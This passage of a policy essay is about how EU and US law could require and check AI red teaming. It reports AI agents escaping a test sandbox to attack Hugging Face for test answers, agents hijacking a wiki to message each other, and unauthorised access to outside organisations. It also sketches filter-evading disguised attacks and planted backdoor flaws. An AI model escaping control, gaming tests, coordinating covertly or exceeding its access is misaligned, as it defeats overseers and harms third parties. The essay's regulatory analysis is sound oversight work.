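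After an incident, engineers need to spend the first hours stopping the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the company could send a simple notice first and a thorough report once the event is over. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems already allow an incomplete first report, as Taylor Wessing (2025) points out.

Whatever the timetable, a company that has to share only the results it has can avoid disclosure by testing less. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for the assessments themselves. For the same reason, regulation that requires disclosure must also require companies to guarantee their red teams' resources.

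### Who should read the results

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. This arrangement encourages candour but would work badly for AI red teams, because an oversight body could not act on an ignored finding without knowing which company had ignored it.

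Arnold and Llerena worry more that information won't reach agencies able to act on it. State agencies often lack the expertise and authority to handle national security threats, yet some state laws restrict what they may share from companies' assessments of their internal models. Wider sharing would help, but it makes companies more guarded. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods quote a regulator describing a belief common among lawyers: "once you share with one branch of government, you share with all of them". One lawyer told them that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, often asked for anything a company had given to another agency. A disclosure law should therefore name every body that may receive the results and limit how each may use them.

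### What lawyers do to written reports

Schwarcz and colleagues offer the best evidence on whether the threat of disclosure makes people write less. They studied privilege, the legal rule that keeps certain communications, such as those between lawyers and clients, out of court. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how hackers got in. Early participants were uneasy about being recorded, so one researcher took notes in each interview instead, and the team later asked participants to check its findings.

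When hackers break into an American company, a lawyer often hires the investigators, in the hope that legal privilege will keep their findings confidential. The bank Capital One did this in 2019 after a thief took the data of 100 million customers. The investigators wrote a thorough report on which defences had failed and how to repair them. In 2020 a court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons even without a lawsuit.

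Many lawyers responded by making sure there was no report to hand over. None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write one, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Several lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. If a company adopted three out of nine and hackers later exploited a weakness that one of the other six would have fixed, the list would help people suing the company.

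This secrecy made it harder for companies to learn from attacks. Investigators said that oral advice got lost when staff left, and that IT departments struggled to get money for repairs without a written report to show senior managers. Lawyers were also most likely to avoid a report when a company's security had been especially poor. Regulators had mixed success in getting reports. One said it often did not ask for them because so many companies had stopped writing them, while a state insurance regulator could usually get what it wanted from insurers because it could revoke their licences.

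The study found a much weaker effect on tests that companies run before any attack, which red teaming before a release more closely resembles. American courts seldom protect such tests from disclosure, yet most interviewees thought that companies kept testing because the benefits far outweighed the legal risk. The wording of reports did suffer, because some lawyers removed dramatic language or blocked reports that marked weaknesses in red. After a terrible assessment, one lawyer told the testers, "we don't want a final report, just keep this in draft form".

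So the study gives little support to the claim that disclosure would stop companies from red teaming, but it does suggest that more findings would be downgraded from "high" to "medium" before they reached the regulator. However, interviews cannot show how common these habits are, and the researchers did not interview companies' in-house lawyers.

AI companies may also have more to fear from lawsuits than the companies in the study. One lawyer thought an assessment was very unlikely to identify the weakness behind a later breach. But an AI red team looks for particular catastrophes in a small number of models, so a victim's lawyer has a better chance of finding a report that predicted the harm. The danger is greatest in the United States, where each side in a lawsuit can demand many of the other's documents. European courts have traditionally ordered less disclosure, but the EU's new Product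 Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and lets courts order a company to produce evidence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### Protecting candour without hiding the facts

Two earlier American proposals would have created a privilege for all cybersecurity work. Schwarcz and colleagues would protect only the response to an attack, because a privilege for tests done beforehand would hide the evidence of whether a company had taken reasonable care. The privilege they propose would cover conversations among a company's staff and with outside experts, and the company could share the material with a regulator or insurer without losing the privilege. In exchange, companies would have to disclose more of the underlying evidence, perhaps through software that automatically preserved it.

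The same division would work for AI. Suppose somebody used the water-plant attack and the plant's owner sued. The court could see the tester's log of 11 June and the head of engineering's reply of 18 June, but not the frank analysis engineers wrote afterwards of what had gone wrong. If the law protected the earlier records too, the risk owner could accept almost any danger in writing without fear of having to defend the decision.

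American courts already follow a similar principle for repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a victim generally cannot cite a safety measure that a company adopted after an accident as proof that the company was at fault. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest extending the principle to companies' responses to cyberattacks. An AI company could then change its filter the day after an incident without its lawyers worrying that the change would look like an admission of fault.

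Official reassurance is easier to give but protects companies less. The European Commission states on its reporting form that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may ease executives' worries, but it doesn't stop victims from relying on the facts in the report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* warns companies of civil claims as well as fines. A regulator could go further and promise never to fine a company merely because its red team found a flaw, while keeping the power to fine it for concealing the finding or failing to respond to it.

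Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies submit anonymous or combined reports, so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem. Such reports would suit a public summary of common weaknesses, but they would be a poor substitute for a register because officials could not tell which company had left a finding unresolved.

Outside testers need a different kind of protection, because the company whose model they attack may sue them or close their accounts. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind companies. The EU's Code of Practice binds its signatories not to retaliate against the independent evaluators they give access to after release, provided the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and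 follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws. The company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. This protection covers only evaluators the company has admitted, so protecting a student who stumbled on the water-plant attack at home would require a broader rule.

### American reporting rules, past and present

The United States came closest to a general duty to share red-team results in October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to give the federal government the results of their red-team tests and describe what they had done in response.

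In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this routine. Every quarter, a company would tell the department whether it was training such a model or planned to do so within six months. The department would then send questions, including some about red teaming, and the company would have 30 days to answer. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the department never adopted the rule.

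| Rule | What officials receive | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | Red-team results and the company's response to them | On an ongoing basis | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Answers to questions, including on red-team results | Notice every quarter; answers within 30 days | Never adopted |
| California's SB 53 | Confidential summaries of risks from internal models; incident reports | Summaries about every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | In force since January 2026 |
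| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; applies from January 2027 |

Under the two federal measures, companies would have given the government the red-team results themselves, in confidence, whether or not they planned a release. They would not have had to do more testing or fix anything, but officials could have compared red teams. The measures' legal basis was fragile because a new president could end the scheme by signing an order.

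The state laws mainly require companies to report on themselves. Before releasing a model, a large developer in California must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The water-plant company could comply with a paragraph on "multi-step cyber requests". The deadlines for reporting incidents are more exact. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives them as 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent.

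New York's law was originally stricter than California's, but when the governor signed it, CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators would largely rewrite it to match. New York's law and a newer Illinois law, SB 315, now define a reportable incident in the same words as California's.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify that they keep them, so the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's restraint is a strength, because disclosure leaves companies free to experiment with safety methods while evidence builds up. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency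 Services will publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a position between them. It presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma: a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules, and one that waits for evidence may act too late. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies verify what they can. The report treats much of the verification as unfinished. California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be and how to sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones. It also needs more people able to evaluate models, and fuller reports of serious incidents. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another now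 works for the office that receives the incident reports, so its writers have inside knowledge of the subject but are not detached observers.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, the state's AI safety law, to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had learned the month before how little the law required.

### What incident reports caught in 2026

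Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien give a timeline in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced, inside a sandbox (a sealed computing environment). Around 9 July 2026, the models found an unknown software flaw and began to break out. They reached the open internet, worked out that Hugging Face probably held the answers to the test, and attacked it between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, and made it public on 21 July.

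The three state laws probably did not require OpenAI to report any of this. They recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena show that three of them require actual harm, at a minimum bodily injury. An official analysis that California Compute (2025) reproduces records that legislators narrowed some of the categories to actual harm late in the bill's passage. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if two further conditions hold:

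- The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing hacking, so this condition is arguably met. It is less clear that the models deceived anybody, since they may simply have used every available means to solve the task.
- The event must demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest condition to satisfy, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

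Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot answer such questions without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. They would require companies to report whatever is most likely to change officials' view of the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard. Covino and colleagues add that companies have to submit little more than a summary even when an incident is reportable. A red-team finding is even less likely to reach the state. The water-plant attack would not be reportable, because it involved no deception by the model and hurt nobody.

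EU law is broader. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must tell the AI Office "without undue delay" about any serious incident and possible ways to correct it. The Act's definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Once a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, the Code of Practice gives it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms.

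*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act, and OpenAI did inform the AI Office. The paper warns that future incidents may not be reportable. One reason is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might still count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case.

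Two other OpenAI incidents show how much reporting depends on the company's own judgement. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had found out. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission had received the report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its deadline. In the second incident, known as RubyGems, the AI Office knew what had happened and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before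 it has to be reported.

The larger gap is that a deadline which starts when a company becomes aware of an incident never starts if the company doesn't look for incidents. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Matias and Zhang (2026) observe in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that once the case was public, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. After a review, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. If Hugging Face's defenders had been less alert, the public might not know about any of these cases.

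Incident reports also leave out near misses. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask OpenAI how often its models try to get around their containment, and to ask the whole industry how many times in the past year a model acted outside its authorised limits. A red team that attacked the sandbox itself could have produced some of those figures before July. If a register had recorded that "models attempted to leave the test environment in 14 of 300 runs, and none succeeded", officials would have had a warning before there was an incident to report.

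MLex reported in September that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring, after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Officials can learn a great deal with these powers, but with both companies they used them after someone's systems had been hacked.

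### A public list of judgement calls

A register would show officials what a red team found, but not the choices that shaped the search. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which a company has to make a judgement that science alone can't settle, such as how to score a model's refusals or how much loss of oversight to tolerate. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, released the model anyway, and said that it would not accept a further loss.

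The taxonomy would follow the stages of the Code of Practice, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. At each stage, a provider would state its decision and the principle behind it. The Office would see which positions were common, which companies repeatedly differed from the rest and why, and it could challenge a choice that a company had previously presented as a technical detail. It would not tell providers what to decide. Martino Lena wants the next revision of the Code to include the taxonomy, and thinks the Office could build a first version from documents companies have already published.

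With a fixed list, the regulator picks the questions, which is an advantage over a general duty to justify decisions. A company that writes its own Model Report can explain some choices at length and omit others. But a company could still answer every question with a bland sentence about balancing safety and usefulness, and the list would miss any choice the Office had not thought of. The taxonomy would also need regular revision to cover new issues, such as the monitoring of a model's reasoning, which became an issue only recently.

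It would work best alongside the register. Suppose one step in the taxonomy were "when to stop testing an attack that has succeeded". Four companies say they continue until several new disguises in a row have failed, and the water-plant company says it stops when a filter blocks the original attack. An official would then know to check that company's register for findings that list only one disguise.

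## Writing the duties into the EU AI Act

The AI Office can already ask a company for a register of its red team's findings, but it would have to ask again for every model. To make the register routine, or to give the other three duties a lasting basis, the EU has to choose a legal instrument. Heavier instruments bind more companies, but they take longer and give opponents more chances to weaken the rule, so it makes sense to use the lightest one that is sufficient.

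### Five legal instruments

| Instrument | Legal basis | Who decides | Rough time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidance | Article 96 | The Commission | Three to nine months | Explains how the Commission reads the rules, but binds no court |
| Updated Code of Practice | Article 56 | The AI Office runs the drafting; companies choose whether to sign | About a year | Commits signatories and gives the AI Office a benchmark for everyone else |
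| Harmonised standard | Article 40 | The Commission requests it; European standards bodies write it | Three years or more | The law presumes that companies following it comply |
| Delegated act amending Annex XI | Article 53(6) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Six months to a year | Changes what providers must document |
| Amendment of the Act | Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Eight months to more than three years | Binds every company it covers |

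These times are estimates based on precedent. In 2025 the Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models about three months after it opened a consultation. The Code's safety chapter took nine months to draft. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chapter's chairs recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and a procedure for emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year cycle would put the first review in mid-2027. The Commission requested its first AI standards in 2023 and was still waiting for some of them in 2026.

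Amendments vary most in how long they take. The original Act took just over three years from proposal to adoption, while the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which has the same treaty basis, took less than eight months. The Omnibus postponed deadlines and, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, also added two prohibitions and gave the AI Office new enforcement powers. But legislators were under time pressure because the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied from August 2026. A bill that only added duties for AI companies would have no such deadline.

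### What the existing words can carry

Guaranteeing resources would require the least new law. The Code already requires "appropriate" resources for the people who manage systemic risk, and adequate time, staff and computing power for evaluation teams. The European Commission could issue guidance that it expects companies to offer at least twenty working days of real access to a near-final model, or explain why they offer less. Its October report on the Code's responsibility measures already interprets "appropriate resources", so a later edition could add the twenty-day figure. A fixed minimum for spending would require an amendment rather than guidance, because what is appropriate depends on the risk.

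Making red teams independent needs three different instruments. Guidance on Measure 8.1 could state that a red team belongs with the executive who monitors risk, not with the head of product. An updated Code could add independence to the qualification criteria for external evaluators, which currently omit it. Protecting the head of the red team from dismissal needs new law, but Article 114 of the treaty cannot be the basis for rules on "the rights and interests of employed persons". The Digital Services Act is based on the same article and still requires the management body's approval before a platform removes its head of compliance, so a narrow rule protecting one position is probably allowed. A ban on dismissing any tester would look much more like employment law and might need a different treaty basis.

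Ordinary testers have some protection in the meantime. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people with contracts under EU law who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office also has an online tool for such reports. But most of the leading companies' testers work in the United States or Britain, so their contracts will often fall outside the directive.

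Guidance could treat downgrading a serious finding as one of the "key decisions" that companies must already record. A duty to respond to every class of finding by a deadline would be a new commitment, which belongs in an updated Code. The Code could also require companies to hold a release until a referee closes any serious finding, since Measure 4.2 already makes release depend on acceptable risk. But a company that disliked this rule could decline to sign the new version, so a hold that applies to every company would require amending the Act.

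The most useful amendment might be a short one adding Article 55 to the obligations that the Commission can enforce by order under Article 93. Officials could then make a company fix a poor testing programme as well as fine it.

The Commission could strengthen disclosure by expanding the description of adversarial testing that Annex XI requires. A delegated act could require the description to include the number of attempts and successes, every severity rating, and the attacks that the team had no time to try. Companies that never signed the Code would have to comply too. But the Commission may amend the annex only "in light of evolving technological developments", so it would have to connect the change to something new, such as AI agents that attack outside systems. Providers would also still hand over this documentation only on request, because that rule is in Article 53 itself and an annex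 cannot change it. Quarterly reporting would need an updated Code for signatories and an amendment to the Act for everyone else.

### Which companies to cover

All four duties suit the providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, as long as there are few such providers. The Code's chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add measures of capability, or let providers contest their classification quickly. The number of providers matters because regulators have to read their registers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. That would be three to four people per provider if there were ten providers, but only about one person for every three providers if there were a hundred.

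High-risk systems have far more providers, and most are much smaller than OpenAI. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add 17 per cent to development costs. A firm that spends €1 million developing a recruitment tool might already have to pay €170,000 to comply. Requiring it to add a separate red team that reports directly to the board would be disproportionate. The worst danger of such a tool is often ordinary discrimination, which statistical tests on many applicants reveal better than a few ingenious attacks.

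These firms need a smaller version of two duties. A harmonised standard on risk management could require them to attack their own systems where misuse is foreseeable, and to record what they did about serious findings. Until such a standard exists, the Commission could issue guidance, since Article 96 expressly provides for guidelines on the high-risk requirements. It has until December 2027, when those requirements start to apply.

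A developer's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its general-purpose models are. A start-up with eighty employees and a rich investor could train a model as dangerous as a large company's. The Code lets small and mid-sized signatories shorten their Model Reports and assign oversight to a single board member. They still need an executive to monitor risk. The Code bars larger signatories from combining that job with product development but does not repeat the ban for smaller ones. Combining the two is reasonable in a company with three executives, provided that someone else gives independent scrutiny. A small developer could use an external evaluator paid from a pooled fund, where a large one would need a protected department. The law should reduce small developers' paperwork without reducing how thoroughly they must search for dangerous flaws.

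Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, must still meet Article 55. Kodama and Chen quote guidelines in which the Commission expects these companies to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. The Commission adds that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. An updated Code would therefore put some pressure on them as well. That pressure is limited because a company can argue that it reaches the same result by other means, and more companies may choose to do so if the Code becomes much stricter than the Act.

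### Whether the Act reaches testing before release

Red teams do most of their work before a model is on sale, the period the Act regulates least clearly. Article 2 exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

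Lawyers disagree about how far the second exemption goes. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recounts what both sides told Euronews after AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. A Commission official replied that Brussels would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once an escaped model affected the EU market. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

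The comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but it only weakly supports the claim that one already exists, because a laboratory that loses a virus has not put it on sale. The exception for real-world testing does not help much either, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data, and an escape is not such a trial.

The Commission's better argument rests on the wording about a model's lifecycle. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must manage systemic risk "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The same position appears in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). On this reading, if a company releases a model in September, the AI Office may examine how the company tested it in June. Brando Benifei,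 a lead negotiator of the Act in the European Parliament, also believes the Commission has the powers it needs. But the lifecycle argument depends on a release. If the company abandons the model in July, it may never have become the model's provider. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation and its main concepts concern placing things on the market.

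Drafters can avoid most of this dispute by attaching each red-team duty to the model's release. Under such a rule, a company could not place a model on the EU market unless its red team had adequate resources, worked independently and received answers to its findings. The company could experiment freely, but it would need a proper record before selling the model. Article 55 arguably works this way already, since a provider that skipped adversarial testing during development would be in breach once it released the model.

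### Models used only inside the company

A duty triggered by release does not cover a model that the company never releases. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

The Act treats internal use of systems and models differently. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, but the duties for general-purpose models apply only when a company places a model on the market. Recital 97 excludes purely internal use from those duties, but Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* stresses that the model must not be essential to a product or service for others and that its use must not affect people's rights. The law firm Freshfields also notes that the Commission's examples of placing a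 model on the market include some internal use.

Pistillo (2025) tries to reconcile these provisions in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Pistillo argues that using a system or model internally brings it under the Act unless the company developed and deployed it only for scientific research. Testing before internal use would fall outside the Act. Pistillo still calls the whole matter an open question.

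The water-plant company might also have a stronger model that it uses only internally. If its engineers use the model to write the software behind a commercial product, the model is arguably essential to that product, and the duties apply. If they use it only to study new training methods, it is probably exempt, even though it is just as dangerous. If the model never runs in Europe, the argument for applying the Act is even weaker. A legal duty should not depend so much on what the company says the model is for. An amendment could explicitly cover internal use, as California's law does, and require red teaming before the model gets access to the internet or the company's own systems.

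### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon have to defend its reading. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the formal investigations, which Bloomberg said were planned for December 2026, could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Separately, according to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI filed no report on the RubyGems incident in May, although the Act required one.

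The Commission's questions suggest what case it might bring. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that it first asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. It later asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That theory fits the lifecycle argument better than the comparison with a virus, because the legal violation would be the poor risk assessment, not the escape.

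If the Commission won, the red-team duties would extend well into development without any new law. But the case could take years, since a company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice. A company might also offer commitments that end the case without a ruling, which would leave the exemption still unclear. Legislators who want certainty about testing and internal use should therefore not wait for the outcome.

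### Duplicate tests and proportionate rules

Companies reasonably complain about repeating the same tests for several governments. Kodama and Chen compare the dangers that California and the EU's Code require companies to assess. Both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. The Code adds harmful manipulation, and California adds serious crimes that a model commits on its own. Companies could test for the shared dangers in one red-teaming campaign for both authorities and record it in one register. The Code already lets signatories reuse assessments that are still appropriate and refer to earlier reports they have sent.

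The same principle should apply between a developer and its customers. The firm with the recruitment tool needs to know which weaknesses the developer hasn't fixed, so it can test whether its own product exposes them. It shouldn't have to repeat the developer's tests for bioweapons.

EU law also requires rules to be proportionate, and the Act sets heavier duties for greater risks. A minimum share of research spending fits poorly with proportionality because the share stays the same however dangerous the model is. The other duties are easier to defend. An adequacy standard varies with the risk by definition, and a duty to respond is a light burden when the red team finds little. Companies could fairly object to a release hold that covered every finding, but limiting the hold to a short list of catastrophic dangers would meet most of that objection.

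### Ways around the duties

Yew and colleagues study "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They expect companies to try to stay outside the AI Act's scope, claim an exemption, or move into a category with lighter rules. Their examples come mostly from other fields. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Chrysler imported a car as a passenger vehicle to save tax, then took out the rear seats so it counted as a light truck under environmental rules. The researchers found little documented avoision of the AI Act itself, which was still new, so their predictions are warnings about incentives, not evidence of what AI companies do.

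A company could avoid the red-team duties by calling its strongest internal model a research project, or by describing a new model as an update of one it had already tested. It could also have one subsidiary train and attack the model and another sell it, so that the seller could truthfully tell the AI Office that it holds no record of the attacks. The law should therefore require the seller to obtain the complete log from whoever did the testing, and should judge an update by how much the model's abilities have changed.

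Replacing a model is harder to deal with because it is often a sensible response to a flaw. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut down a model and switched to another. The replacement may share the weakness, particularly if the company built it with the same data and methods. A class of findings should stay open in the register until the red team has repeated the attacks on the replacement.

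Weil advises American providers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude use in the EU from their contracts. If European customers really cannot use the model, the provider is lawfully staying out of the EU market rather than evading the Act. But strict duties can then deprive Europeans of access to a model, as well as burden companies.

### One company under all four duties

Suppose all four duties apply to the water-plant company when its red team starts work on 1 June. Under the presumptive minimum, the team has until 26 June. A board committee appointed the team's head, so she can ask the committee for more time without going through the head of engineering. The tester records the attack on 11 June, which starts the response period. As in the earlier example of a hold on release, the referee confirms the "high" rating on 23 June, and the company notifies the AI Office the same day.

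The Office searches its registers and finds that another company blocked a similar attack with a filter in April, but a new disguise got past it in May. It sends a warning, without naming the other company, and asks how many disguises the red team has tried. The team has tried one, and the committee extends the testing until 3 July. The team finds two more disguises that work, and the model comes out on 13 July, about two weeks late, with a better safeguard. The extra paperwork is modest because the same register entry serves as the executives' answer, the notice to the Office and part of the Model Report.

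Each step depended on another duty. Without protection, the tester might have mentioned the attack to a colleague instead of recording it, leaving the Office with nothing to compare. The head of engineering could have ended the campaign on 10 June if its time had not been guaranteed.

Some invented figures illustrate how a single duty can backfire. A company repairs a dangerous flaw only if the red team finds it, records it at its true severity, and gets the executives to act. Multiplying the chances of these three steps gives the chance of a repair.

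| Duties in force | Team finds the flaw | Team records it honestly | Executives act | Chance of a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Disclosure | 60% | 30% | 80% | 14% |
| Disclosure and independence | 60% | 80% | 80% | 38% |
| Duty to respond | 30% | 50% | 80% | 12% |
| Duty to respond and resources | 80% | 50% | 80% | 32% |
| All four | 80% | 80% | 90% | 58% |

In the second row, executives act more often because officials are watching, but lawyers and managers press the testers to write less. Interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues make that pressure plausible, though they found it mostly in reports written after an attack. In the fourth row, executives who must answer every finding cut the testing short to have fewer to answer.

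Nobody has measured any of these rates, and the result is sensitive to them. In this example, disclosure alone still does some good if honest recording stays above about 31 per cent, and a duty to respond does some good if the team still finds more than 37.5 per cent of flaws. The table is therefore a reason to consider the order in which the duties are introduced, not a reason to reject disclosure.

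### The order of adoption

Guidance can largely establish the two duties that protect the others, so the Commission could start by publishing its expectations on the red team's resources and place in the company during 2027. The next revision of the Code could add the requirements for answering findings and for the quarterly register, with a delegated act extending the register's contents to companies that have not signed. An amendment to the Act would come last, to add dismissal protection, close the gap in Article 93 and cover models used only inside companies. The Commission could propose it when it evaluates whether the AI Office has enough powers, which the Act already requires it to do by August 2028.

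Under this order, officials would wait a year or more for routine access to red-team findings while companies release several generations of models. The AI Office could shorten the wait by using its existing powers to ask the few leading providers for the complete testing log of one recent model each. It could then use the replies to work out what the register should contain.

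## Checking that the duties are met in substance

A company could give the AI Office a complete testing log and still have a red team that exists mainly for show. The log might contain hundreds of attacks that nobody expected to work and repairs that nobody tested. An inspector can use five kinds of evidence to detect this, and a company that fakes one kind will struggle to keep the others consistent with it.

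| Evidence | A working red team | A team kept for show |
|---|---|---|
| Records of findings | Serious findings stay open until the team has repeated the attack | Most findings close in the last days before release |
| Retests | The old attacks and variations on them now fail | Only the original wording fails |
| Staff interviews | Testers can name a release that they changed or delayed | Testers don't know what happened to their reports |
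| External results | Outsiders mostly find flaws that the team already knew about | Outsiders quickly find serious flaws that the team missed |
| Planted flaws | The team finds most of them | The team finds only the obvious ones |

### Records, retests and interviews

An inspector should check when findings were closed, which ratings were changed and who approved the changes before looking at the totals. A company that has closed 38 of its 40 findings may have been less diligent than one that has closed 25, for example if it closed 30 of them by lowering their ratings the day before release.

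The inspector should next pick closed findings at random and repeat the attacks. If the company had failed to fix one in five of them, a sample of fifteen would include at least one unfixed finding about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁵). The inspector should also vary each attack, because the water-plant company's filter would pass a retest that used only maintenance tickets.

Interviews can reveal pressure that nobody wrote down. The inspector, not the company, should choose whom to interview, and should speak to them without their managers present. It helps to ask questions whose answers can be checked, such as which attack a tester wanted to try but couldn't, or who last changed one of her ratings. Confidentiality is difficult in a team of five, because a manager can easily guess who complained. Interviewing the whole team, along with people who have recently left, makes it harder to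 guess.

Comparing the red team's results with an external evaluator's gives a rough estimate of how many classes of weakness both missed. Suppose the red team finds 30 classes and the evaluator finds 20, with 12 on both lists. The red team found 60 per cent of the evaluator's classes, so if it found the same share of all classes, there are about 50. The two lists together contain 38, which leaves about 12 that neither found. This estimate assumes that the two searches were independent. If both began with the same published attacks, their results would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

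### Twenty planted flaws

The inspector tests the red team itself by having engineers plant known flaws in a copy of the model that the company will never release. For example, the engineers might train the copy to give instructions for making a fictitious poison whenever a request looks like a school worksheet, or remove one rule from a filter. The red team doesn't know how many flaws there are or where to look.

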